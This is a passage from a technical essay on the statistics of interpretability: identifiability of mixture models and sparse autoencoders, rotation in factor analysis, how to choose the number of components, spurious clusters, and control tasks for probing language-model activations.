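For small distances, the required sample grows as $1/d^8$, so halving the distance multiplies it by up to 256.

Interpretability studies use large samples, but they also fit many components. The largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted had only about 3,000 activations per component. Two neighbouring components of that size, one standard deviation apart, would have far fewer activations than the 15,000 observations in the table. Activations from the same text are also correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones. Many of the fitted components may be much further apart, in which case the problem does not arise. The distances are easy to compute from the fitted centres and covariances, and a report of discovered regions should include them.

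### Several views of the same item

The symbol example also becomes easier if the analyst can observe each item more than once. Suppose each item keeps its hidden category and gives several symbols, which are independent given the category. The table adds two more explanations. In the blurred split, there are two equally common categories, one that gives u with probability 0.79 and one that gives it with probability 0.21. In the continuum, there are no categories. Each item has its own probability of giving u, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items.

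| Explanation | Share of u | Share of uu | Share of uuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven categories | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Clean split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blurred split | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Continuum | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If the data come from uneven categories, pairs of symbols rule out the clean split, but they cannot distinguish uneven categories from the blurred split. Triples can, and they leave only one explanation with two categories. But they cannot distinguish the blurred split from the continuum, because the two assign the same probability to each sequence of three symbols. So analysts can recover the two categories from triples only if they already know that there are two. *On identifiability of mixtures of independent distribution laws* (2014) states the general result that a mixture is never identifiable from finitely many categorical variables if the number of categories is unlimited.

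Allman and colleagues assume that the number of categories is known, which they call crucial to their approach. Building on J. Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, they show that three views that are independent given the category are enough to determine a unique decomposition, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume in the parameter space. For continuous views, the components don't have to be Gaussian, but their distributions must meet a mild condition. If there are more than three variables, the analyst can gather them into three groups and treat each group as a view.

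Counting parameters is not a safe substitute for such a theorem. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three categories and four yes-or-no variables. Infinitely many parameter values give the same data in this model, even though it has only 14 parameters and the data can vary in 15 dimensions. This happens because the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions.

A token's activations at different layers of a language model can't serve as the views, because they are far from independent given the category. They all contain the token's initial vector, so the activations for "March" and "1987" are likely to differ at layer 9 in much the same way as at layer 8. A mixture that assumes independence can explain this leftover correlation only by adding categories, such as one for months and one for years. Months and years do differ, but the mixture would separate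 them because its independence assumption was false.

Token positions have a related problem, because attention copies information between them and words in one document share a topic. Running the network on three unrelated sentences removes these links. But if all three sentences contain the same phrase, the views share the phrase as well as its category, and the method will tend to recover individual phrases. Using different phrases from one category, such as three different dates, would avoid this, but choosing them requires the label that the probe was meant to do without. A possible compromise is to use items that the text already groups together, such as the entries in one column of a table. The researcher would then have to check that the views are uncorrelated within each fitted category.

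### Which changes can go unnoticed

Squires and Ravikumar offer a general way to find the ambiguities of a model. They divide it into a distribution over concepts, which describes how often each combination of concepts occurs, and a mixing rule, which turns concepts into activations. Now suppose someone recodes the concepts, for instance by swapping two of them or by replacing two amounts with their sum and difference. The recoding goes unnoticed only if it passes two tests:

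- The recoded concepts still have a distribution that the model allows.
- Some allowed mixing rule turns the recoded concepts into the same activations.

Their intersection theorem shows that only recodings on both lists can cause ambiguity. If all of these are harmless changes, such as reordering, the model is identifiable. The theorem requires a technical condition, roughly that the noise in the mixing rule never makes two different concept distributions indistinguishable. The symbol example violates this condition.

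If the mixing rule is linear and the model has no more concepts than the activation has dimensions, the rule can absorb any invertible linear recoding of the concepts, so linearity alone leaves many possible decompositions. Requiring the concepts to be independent and to have variance 1 narrows the recodings to rotations and reflections. If the concepts are Gaussian, all of these remain possible, because rotating or reflecting the concepts doesn't change their joint distribution. If at most one concept is Gaussian, a classical result by Comon shows that only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined. For example, two independent uniform variables with variance 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the two coordinates are no longer independent.

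When the components are very flexible, the data do not single out one decomposition. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to split a language model's answers by the strategy behind them, such as adding a list of numbers from left to right or in pairs. Each of their components is a full language model that can reproduce the whole distribution of answers alone. A decomposition with identical components therefore fits perfectly, and so might one that sorts the answers by wording. Standard training preserved the distribution of answers but left the strategy variable largely unused. Altabaa and Lafferty recovered the strategies by giving more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict. The evidence for their decomposition is that it matched known strategies, since the fit alone could not have selected it.

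### Rotation in factor analysis

The rotation problem affects the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama and Gemma. Each component is a factor analysis model, which describes an activation, measured from the component's centre, as

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The columns of $W$, called loadings, are the main directions of variation, $z$ holds the position along each of them, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The covariance of $x$ is $WW^\top + \Psi$. For any rotation $Q$,

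$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so $W$ and $WQ$ give exactly the same distribution. Suppose one loading is (3, 0) and follows the topic of a text, and another is (0, 1) and follows its tense. Turning them by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), both of which mix topic with tense. The fit does not change at all. It determines the plane that the loadings span, but not the axes within it.

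Shafran and colleagues explain this clearly and conclude that the subspace, not any single loading, is the meaningful object. They follow that rule when they compare their decomposition's interpretability with that of SAEs. Elsewhere, though, they label single loadings. For each loading, they collected the 12 contexts at either end of the axis and had a language model judge whether the variation was semantic or syntactic. They report that the share of semantic loadings rises with the number of components. For the region around the word "National", they list one loading that promotes "League" and "Hockey" and another that promotes "Commission" and "Congress".

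These descriptions may well be accurate for the directions examined, since a direction in a meaningful subspace can be meaningful too. But the fit gives no reason to prefer those directions to others in the same subspace. Training started from random loadings, and under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting loadings rotates the final ones by the same amount. The list for "National" is therefore best read as a sample of the region's variation, not an inventory of its factors. A convention such as ordering the axes by variance can settle which axes to use, but those axes then partly reflect the convention.

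### What a unique sparse dictionary requires

For SAEs, the intersection theorem recovers a classical result. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $s$ dictionary directions, and any $2s$ directions are linearly independent. Two different codes with at most $s$ active features each differ in at most $2s$ entries, so they cannot give the same activation. Squires and Ravikumar show that the dictionary is then unique up to the order and scale of its features.

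SAE training does not enforce the independence condition, so they suggest checking it afterwards. An exact check is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries, but a shortcut uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Every set of fewer than $1 + 1/\mu$ directions is independent. This test is very conservative. For 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, even the most evenly spread directions have a $\mu$ of at least about 0.015, which limits the guarantee to 34 active features. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the limit to one. Failing the test is weak evidence of ambiguity, since any 4,096 directions from a randomly drawn dictionary would be independent.

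The other assumptions are harder to meet. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the sums are not exact. The theorem also requires every combination of up to $s$ concepts to occur. If two concepts only appear together, an SAE can replace their directions with two mixtures of those directions and use no more features. Text contains many such pairs, and the particular directions an SAE learns for them are not evidence about the network.

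Sparsity requirements also differ in which quantity they apply to. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives, under its own assumptions, that an activation is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of concept probabilities. Many solutions give the same activation, so the method, like an SAE, adds a sparsity requirement. An SAE requires most features to be zero. In Concept Component Analysis, a zero means that a concept is certainly present, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the method instead requires most of the probabilities to be near zero. The two requirements may therefore favor different decompositions of the same activations.

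### The form of an SAE limits the concepts it can find

The uniqueness result covers the dictionary but not the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes how active each feature is. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder also limits which concepts a single feature can isolate. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active wherever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. If a concept forms a cluster near the origin with other clusters all around it, any such region that contains the cluster also contains some of its neighbours, so no single feature can be active for that concept alone.

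Hindupur and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, only some of which a flat boundary could separate from the rest. They scored each feature as a detector for a cluster, with an F1 of 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. The best ReLU features reached 1 for a separable cluster and at most about 0.5 for an inseparable one. They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points. SpaDE reached 1 for both kinds of cluster.

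A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, occupying 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$, its fixed number of active features, exceeded the cluster's dimension. With a small $k$, it described the low-dimensional clusters well but the high-dimensional ones badly. The other designs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster.

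SpaDE scored perfectly on clusters that were compact and separated by distance, exactly as it assumes, so the score is less impressive than it looks. It also split one cluster into two subclusters that were not in the data. Hindupur and colleagues do not present SpaDE as the best design for every case. They obtained similar results on real activations, including those of a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. In that transformer, SpaDE had features that matched parts of speech perfectly, and the ReLU features scored lower. This comparison was possible because the parts of speech were known. When the answer is unknown, the fit may not show which design is appropriate, since different SAEs generally achieve similar reconstruction error at similar sparsity.

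The designs also differ in which activations they can reproduce. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains that a dictionary of directions can scale a feature up without limit, whereas a dictionary of points can only reproduce activations that lie between its points. If a dictionary of points uses a dozen points to cover a ring of activations, that number describes the dictionary and doesn't show that the network has a dozen categories.

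### A procedure for claims about structure

A researcher can apply these results before interpreting any component. The first step is to specify the full model class, including the shape and number of the components or features, what must be independent or sparse, and the form of any encoder. The next is to list the changes that leave the fit the same, using a theorem if one exists and algebra otherwise. The claim should then include only properties that those changes preserve.

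| Model class | Changes that leave the fit the same | What can be claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed classes fitted to yes-or-no labels | Splitting a class into copies | The pooled score for "yes" |
| Two hidden categories, one two-valued symbol per item | Any weights and probabilities with the same average | The share of each symbol |
| Finite Gaussian mixture | Reordering components | Weights, centres and covariances |
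| Mixture of factor analysers | Reordering components; rotating the loadings within one | Weights, centres and subspaces |
| Sparse dictionary that meets the conditions above | Reordering and rescaling features | Feature directions |

Every entry in the last column depends on the model class being right. Squires and Ravikumar describe the case where it is wrong as an open problem for their theory. Near-ties, such as merging two components less than a standard deviation apart, also belong on the list of changes, because a realistic sample may not be enough to rule them out.

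A researcher who is unsure whether a finding would hold after a change can make the change and repeat the analysis. For the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues, the researcher would multiply each $W$ by a random rotation and label the new loadings in the same way. If the share of semantic loadings still rises with the number of components, the trend does not depend on the particular axes that training produced. If the "League" and "Commission" directions disappear from the region around "National", they were two of many possible descriptions of how that region varies.

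## Choose the number of components and spot the spurious ones

The uniqueness theorem for Gaussian mixtures assumes exactly Gaussian components. With real activations, the analyst has to choose the number of components, $K$, and cannot do so from fit alone. A mixture with $K+1$ components can reproduce any mixture with $K$, so the best achievable likelihood (the probability density the model assigns to the data) never falls when $K$ rises. The common methods therefore weigh the improvement in fit against something else, but all of them can return components that match no distinct group.

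### Why the standard likelihood-ratio test fails

Statisticians often compare a model with $K$ components to one with $K+1$ using the statistic $\Lambda = 2(\ell_{K+1} - \ell_K)$, where $\ell_K$ is the maximised log-likelihood of the model with $K$ components. If the smaller model is true, $\Lambda$ normally follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter, and an unusually large value is evidence for the larger model.

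The proof of this result requires the truth to correspond to a single point in the larger model's parameter space, and that point can't be on the edge. Mixtures break both parts of that condition. Suppose the data come from one Gaussian and the analyst fits two. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) explains that the larger model can express the truth by giving the spare component zero weight, wherever its centre is, or by making the two components identical, whatever their weights. The truth therefore corresponds to many points, and those with zero weight are on the edge of the parameter space. Because the spare component has no true location, fitting it amounts to trying every location and keeping the one where chance has put slightly too many data points. A chi-squared table doesn't account for that search. If every component also has its own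 variance, the likelihood has no maximum, because a component centred on one data point can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking towards zero width.

Simulation can replace the table. In a bootstrap test that McLachlan proposed in 1987, the analyst fits $K$ components, draws many artificial datasets from the fitted mixture, computes $\Lambda$ for each, and checks whether the value from the real data exceeds nearly all of them. The test is slow, and Celeux and colleagues report that analysts rarely use such tests to choose $K$. It also doesn't address misspecification, because rejecting "exactly $K$ Gaussians" is evidence for another group only if every group is Gaussian.

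### What the common criteria reward

Information criteria subtract a penalty from the fit. If $d_K$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of data points, the three best-known ones are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell_K + 2d_K, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ell_K + d_K \log n$$

$$\text{ICL} = \text{BIC} + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(r(x_i))$$

and the analyst picks the $K$ with the lowest value. $H(r(x_i))$ is the entropy of a point's responsibilities, which is zero when one component clearly owns the point.

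AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is designed to choose a model that predicts new data well. The analyst can measure this directly with held-out likelihood, by fitting the mixture to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how probable the data are under each $K$, averaged over the parameters. It penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC, which can be too strict in small samples. *A right-truncated Poisson mixture model for analyzing count data* (2025) reports that BIC tends to find too few components in such samples and that AIC does better. If the model is right, BIC finds the true count given enough data, at least when the components have bounded densities. On real data, Celeux and colleagues observe that BIC has a marked tendency to choose a large count, or even the highest one tried.

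*Flexible Mixture Modeling with the Polynomial Gaussian Cluster-Weighted Model* (2012) notes that two components may represent a single cluster, and that the entropy term in the integrated completed likelihood (ICL) discourages this by penalising components that share points. *Model based clustering of multinomial count data* (2022) uses ICL because BIC may find too many clusters. ICL is not designed to find the true number of components. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) shows that it may miss that number even with unlimited data from a correct model. The paper argues that this is not a defect, since the relevant number of classes can differ from the number of components.

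A Bayesian analyst can instead put a prior on $K$ and compute the posterior, the probability of each count given the data. The posterior can be spread over many counts. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) applied this method to the velocities of 82 galaxies, a standard test case, and no count received more than 19 percent. The posterior also depends on the prior for the component centres. A very wide prior favours fewer components, even though it looks uninformative, because each new component then spreads its probability over many locations that the data rule out.

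### One heavy-tailed group or two groups?

BIC favours an extra component with $p$ parameters when its average gain in log-likelihood, $g$, satisfies

$$2ng > p \log n$$

The gain is in nats per data point (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In one dimension, each extra Gaussian adds three parameters: a centre, a variance and a weight.

The table applies this rule to three distributions. The Laplace distribution is a single group with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The best single Gaussian has an average log-likelihood 0.072 nats per point below that of the true distribution, and adding a second Gaussian with the same centre but a different spread closes most of that gap. The other two distributions each contain two real, equally common Gaussian groups. All figures are approximate.

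| Data | Gain from a second Gaussian (nats per point) | Entropy of responsibilities (nats per point) | BIC favours two from | ICL favours two from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Laplace group | 0.065 | 0.54 | 110 points | Never |
| Two groups, 2 standard deviations apart | 0.010 | 0.36 | 1,100 points | Never |
| Two groups, 4 standard deviations apart | 0.17 | 0.06 | 30 points | 50 points |

Neither BIC nor ICL chooses the right number of components in all three cases. BIC needs only a tenth as many samples to split the single Laplace group as it needs to separate the two closer groups, because the gain in fit depends only on how badly one Gaussian fits the data. ICL avoids the spurious component at every sample size because its entropy penalty always exceeds the gain in fit, but for the same reason it never separates the two closer groups.

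With enough data, even a tiny misfit justifies another component under the BIC rule. A three-parameter component that improves the fit by 0.001 nats per point satisfies the rule from about 14,400 points. One that improves it by a millionth of a nat per point needs about 26 million, and Shafran and colleagues fitted each of their mixtures to 100 million activations.

### Spurious classes in practice

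Psychologists met this problem when they used mixture models to look for types of people. In *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* (2003), Bauer and Curran simulated repeated measurements from a single population. When the measurements were not normally distributed, the usual criteria tended to favour two classes over one. A second class in such data may therefore reflect the shape of the distribution rather than a second type of person.

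Celeux and colleagues show two ways such components can arise. They fitted a three-component mixture to measurements of enzyme activity, then four-component mixtures under two different priors on the weights. One prior favoured overlapping components, and the fit split the largest component, of weight 0.61, into neighbours of weight 0.38 and 0.23 that followed its skewed shape. The other prior favoured small components, and the fit added one of weight 0.012 to cover the largest observations. All three fits gave similar densities, so the data alone hardly distinguished them, though they suggest quite different explanations of the enzyme's activity.

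### The posterior can rule out every finite count

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that more data make the problem worse. Their theorem concerns independent observations from a density $f_0$ that is not a finite mixture of the chosen component family, for example because the true groups are only nearly Gaussian. It makes two assumptions:

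- Finite mixtures from the family can approximate $f_0$ as closely as one likes, and the prior gives some probability to every such neighbourhood of $f_0$.
- The family is continuous and identifiable, and a component whose parameters run off to an extreme becomes either a spike or completely flat.

Gaussians with free means and covariances meet the second assumption. The conclusion is that, for every finite $k$,

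$$P(K = k \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

The proof has two steps. First, by a classical result, the posterior concentrates on densities closer and closer to $f_0$. Second, mixtures with at most $k$ components cannot come arbitrarily close to $f_0$. If a sequence of them did, its components would either converge, making $f_0$ itself a mixture of at most $k$ components, or turn into spikes or flat distributions, in which case the sequence could not converge to $f_0$. So for every $k$, some neighbourhood of $f_0$ contains no mixture with at most $k$ components, and the posterior eventually concentrates there.

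Capping the number of components does not help. If the prior allows at most $\tilde k$ components, the posterior typically concentrates on exactly $\tilde k$. Cai and colleagues showed this by fitting Gaussian mixtures to data from two Laplace groups, with a uniform prior on one to six components. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to six. When the two groups were Gaussian, it concentrated on two.

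Even a very small misfit can inflate the number of components. In another experiment, 99 percent of the data came from two Gaussians and 1 percent from a Laplace distribution, and the posterior still moved to higher counts as the sample grew. The same happened with real measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells the posterior matched the known number of cell types, but only because the sample was small, and with more cells it exceeded that number.

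The fitted density still converges to the truth, but by using more and more components. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so a nearly correct model may behave well at any realistic sample size. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagnosis to likelihood-based criteria in general. These criteria optimise prediction, whereas someone looking for real groups wants an explanation and should be willing to accept a somewhat worse fit to get one.

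### Dirichlet process mixtures add small clusters

A Dirichlet process mixture replaces the choice of $K$ with a prior on the number of occupied clusters. It allows infinitely many components, of which any dataset occupies a finite number. Under the prior, the expected number of occupied clusters grows roughly as $\alpha \log n$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $\alpha$ is a setting called the concentration parameter. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about 7.5 for 1,000 points and 19 for 100 million.

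Miller and Harrison explain that the prior also favours a few large clusters alongside many tiny ones. They simulated data from three Gaussians and fitted both a Dirichlet process mixture and a finite mixture with a prior on $K$. The finite mixture's posterior settled on three components, but the Dirichlet process mixture kept adding tiny clusters and its posterior did not settle on three. They had already proved that this failure typically persists however large the sample is. It occurs even when the components have exactly the right shape, so it is separate from the problem Cai and colleagues identified.

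The wrong component shape seems to cause larger errors in practice. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested both problems on simulated data with four groups. At 10,000 points, Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the count only moderately. Analysts usually condense the thousands of groupings sampled from a posterior into one representative grouping. Two methods for doing this recovered four clusters in all 50 datasets, but another returned 161 clusters for one dataset. The researchers then used components that could not represent correlation between the two variables. The model covered the one correlated group with several components, and the best summary gave seven clusters in most datasets.

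They found the same pattern in data on 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types, using ten genes.

| Components | Most probable count, prior on $K$ | Most probable count, Dirichlet process | Agreement with known cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow correlation | 8 | 8 | 0.35–0.38 |
| No correlation | 16 | 18 | 0.33–0.35 |

Agreement here is the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for chance groupings and is 1 for identical ones. Doubling the number of clusters barely changed agreement, because the extra clusters mostly subdivided larger ones. Chaumeny and colleagues conclude that such results often remain interpretable even though the count is wrong. A nearly correct count also doesn't ensure that the clusters match the cell types. The first row has eight clusters for seven cell types, but an agreement of only 0.38.

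### What BIC would require of a region in Gemma

The mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama and Gemma have many more parameters per component. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a region needs 2,304 numbers for its centre, 23,040 for its ten loadings and one for its weight. The regions share their noise variances. Allowing for the free rotation of the loadings leaves about 25,300 parameters. With 100 million activations, BIC favours another region if it gains more than

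$$\frac{25{,}300 \times \log(10^8)}{2 \times 10^8} \approx 0.0023 \text{ nats per activation}$$

This is an average over all activations. For a region that holds one activation in 8,000, the whole gain has to come from its own 12,500 activations, at about 19 nats each. Moving the region's centre by 0.13 noise standard deviations in every dimension is enough to produce that gain, because small departures from the assumed shape add up quickly in so many dimensions.

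The calculation also treats the activations as independent, but activations from the same document are not. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and, at the extreme, each document carries only as much information as a single observation. The sample size is then 100,000, and the bar rises to about 1.5 nats per activation, over 600 times higher. The right value lies somewhere between these limits, but BIC can't be used to find it. Dependence within documents also affects held-out likelihood. If the analyst splits the data by token, the test set contains neighbours of the training tokens, so regions that only capture particular documents will seem to generalise. Splitting by document removes most of this effect.

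### How the regions change with the count

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures with 1K, 8K and 32K components at two depths in each model, about a third and two thirds of the way through, using text from The Pile, a large public collection. They then measured the average squared reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The last column shows results for k-means, a cruder method that replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 points.

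| Model and layer | 1K regions | 8K regions | 32K regions | 32K points (k-means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The error mostly keeps falling, though by less at each step, and no count stands out as the natural one. In the last column, 1,000 regions with ten directions each do about as well as 32,000 bare points, or better, in all four layers. The same activations can therefore seem to need 1,000 units or 32,000, depending on the shape of the unit.

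These errors also show how little BIC can settle here. If the noise were equal in every dimension, the fall in error from 1.098 to 0.896 in Gemma's layer 6 would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 230 nats per activation. The BIC penalty for the 7,000 extra regions is 16 nats if every token counts as an observation and more than 10,000 if only documents do. BIC would choose 8K regions in the first case and 1K in the second.

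To see what the regions contain, Shafran and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label each sampled region broad or narrow after reading 25 contexts with high likelihood under it. A narrow region covers a specific pattern of words, such as "in" in varying contexts, and a broad one covers a theme, such as films. The model's labels matched people's on all 29 regions that people also labelled. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew markedly as the number of regions increased. In Llama it grew less, and most regions were still broad at 32K.

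Shafran and colleagues infer that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning. They suggest that differences in architecture, such as normalisation and attention design, may explain part of this contrast. The contrast is reasonable evidence of some difference between the models, because they used the same procedure and the same numbers of components, $K$, for both. A claim about one model alone, such as "Gemma organises its activations by token", is weaker and needs to include the value of $K$, because the proportion of narrow regions in Gemma depends on it.

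The labels also can't be used to identify spurious components. If a fit splits a coherent group of film contexts in two, both parts still consist of film contexts, and a reader will find a clear theme in each. GPT-5-mini could answer that a region had no pattern, but rarely did. We would expect this result if the regions were real groups, but also if they were arbitrary pieces of a space where similar contexts lie close together.

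Shafran and colleagues propose that a concept may span several Gaussians rather than just one, because neighbouring components often share a theme. They also suggest that a higher count may mainly split broad concepts further, which would fit their finding that adding components did not consistently improve steering of the models' output. Both suggestions agree with the statistics above, since a curved or heavy-tailed group needs several Gaussians and the number it gets depends on the sample size and the cap. Judging how much the shared themes prove would also require knowing how often randomly paired components share one.

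### Signs of a spurious component

No single feature of a component proves it spurious, because real groups can produce the same signs. Each sign does suggest a specific check.

| Sign | Spurious explanation | Real group that looks the same | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same centre as another component, different spread | Heavy tails | A tight group inside a looser one | Refit with heavier-tailed components |
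| Small weight, at the edge of a large component | Skew or outliers | A rare group | Look for a gap in density between the two |
| Next to a similar component, with no dip between them | One curved or elongated group | Two overlapping groups | Allow more directions per component |
| Appears only in larger samples | A small misfit that has become worth a component | A rare group that now has enough examples | See whether splits continue as the sample grows |

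The checks in the first and third rows change the shape of the components. In the mouse data, sixteen clusters became eight when the model allowed correlation, so the extra eight depended on ruling correlation out. But a component that is flexible enough can also absorb two real groups.

### Remedies and what they cost

Miller and Dunson proposed a way to make the posterior tolerate small misfits in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015). An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data within some distance $R$ of them. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures misfit in nats, and $R$ has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately

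$$p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\alpha/(\alpha + n)}$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the concentration parameter. The exponent reduces the weight of each observation, so $n$ observations count as $n\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, which is always less than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, even 100 million activations count as about 1,000, so a component that gains 0.001 nats per activation never reaches the 14,400 activations it would need under BIC. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies the method to measurements of individual cells, where samples are huge and cell types only roughly match any standard distribution.

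However, coarsening also hides real groups if they are rare. A group that makes up one activation in 10,000 and gains 5 nats per member contributes only 0.0005 nats on average, less than the spurious component in the example. This would seriously limit anyone trying to count the kinds of a rare behaviour such as deception.

Li and colleagues check the components one at a time instead. Their accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion compares the data assigned to each component, weighted by responsibility, with the distribution that the component is supposed to have. If $D_k$ is the discrepancy for component $k$ and $\rho$ is the tolerated amount, the criterion is

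$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, D_k - \rho)$$

and the analyst takes the smallest $K$ that minimises it. With Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\rho = 0.1$ nats, the criterion would keep the Laplace group whole, because its misfit is only 0.072, and would separate the groups four standard deviations apart, whose misfit to a single Gaussian is 0.17. It would merge the two closer groups, whose misfit is about 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the true count for mixtures if the tolerance is right and every smaller count fits clearly worse. The tolerance is still a judgement about how irregular a real group may be. In 2,304 dimensions, estimating the discrepancy from a few thousand activations per component would be hard as well.

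Another option is to fit many Gaussians and merge them afterwards. Merging suits the idea that a concept spans several components, and it keeps the good density estimate. But the analyst needs a stopping rule, which then determines the count. A rule based on overlap tends to join real groups that lie close together, as ICL does. If a language model decides which components share a theme, the merged categories partly depend on that model, so they are weaker evidence about how the network under study groups things. Chaumeny and colleagues also mention a method by Guha and others that removes small surplus clusters with a guarantee of consistency, but it requires a theoretical rate for each type of model.

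The easiest remedy is to report results across several counts instead of looking for one correct number. A researcher could report each claim at 1K, 8K and 32K components, and repeat the fits on 1, 10 and 100 percent of the documents. If the preferred count keeps rising as documents are added, it partly reflects the size of the sample. A claim such as "Llama has a higher share of broad regions than Gemma" doesn't depend on choosing the right count if it holds at every count. "Llama has 8,000 kinds of context" cannot pass this test, because the researcher set the number. This approach requires several large fits instead of one, and the main result is less striking.

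## Run the probe where the right answer is known

Reporting a finding at several component counts helps guard against its depending on one arbitrary setting, but a network that had learned nothing might still give a similar result. Nobody knows the true structure of Llama's or Gemma's activations, so researchers have to test their probes on cases where they know the answer. In a null test, they run the same analysis where the claimed structure is absent by construction, which shows how often the probe finds structure that isn't there. In a planted-structure test, they put known structure into synthetic data and measure how much of it the probe misses.

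### Control tasks

The best-known null test for labelled probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes on ELMo could identify parts of speech with over 97 percent accuracy, but it was unclear whether this reflected ELMo or the probe's ability to learn the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave the probe a second task with random answers. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Learning these tags would not have helped ELMo in training, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

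| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its extra capacity mainly helps it memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

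Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6 percent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. That small gap suggests the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but the gap in selectivity was much larger, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words.

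Control tasks have weaknesses of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model through prompts scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, its selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to control accuracy. A network that keeps track of which word it is processing also makes the control task easier.

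A control is most informative when it preserves the shortcut that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so they had detected more than position.

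A mixture or an SAE uses no labels during fitting, so shuffling labels can only test how well its categories match annotations afterwards. For that test, the analyst has to shuffle whole independent units. Liu's video study found that about one bowling video in ten received a different symbol from the archery videos. If there were ten videos of each action, shuffling the action labels among the 20 videos would put the odd one in the bowling group half the time. The p-value would then be about 0.5, whereas Liu reported very small values.

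### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after this demonstration and propose a matching test for neural networks:

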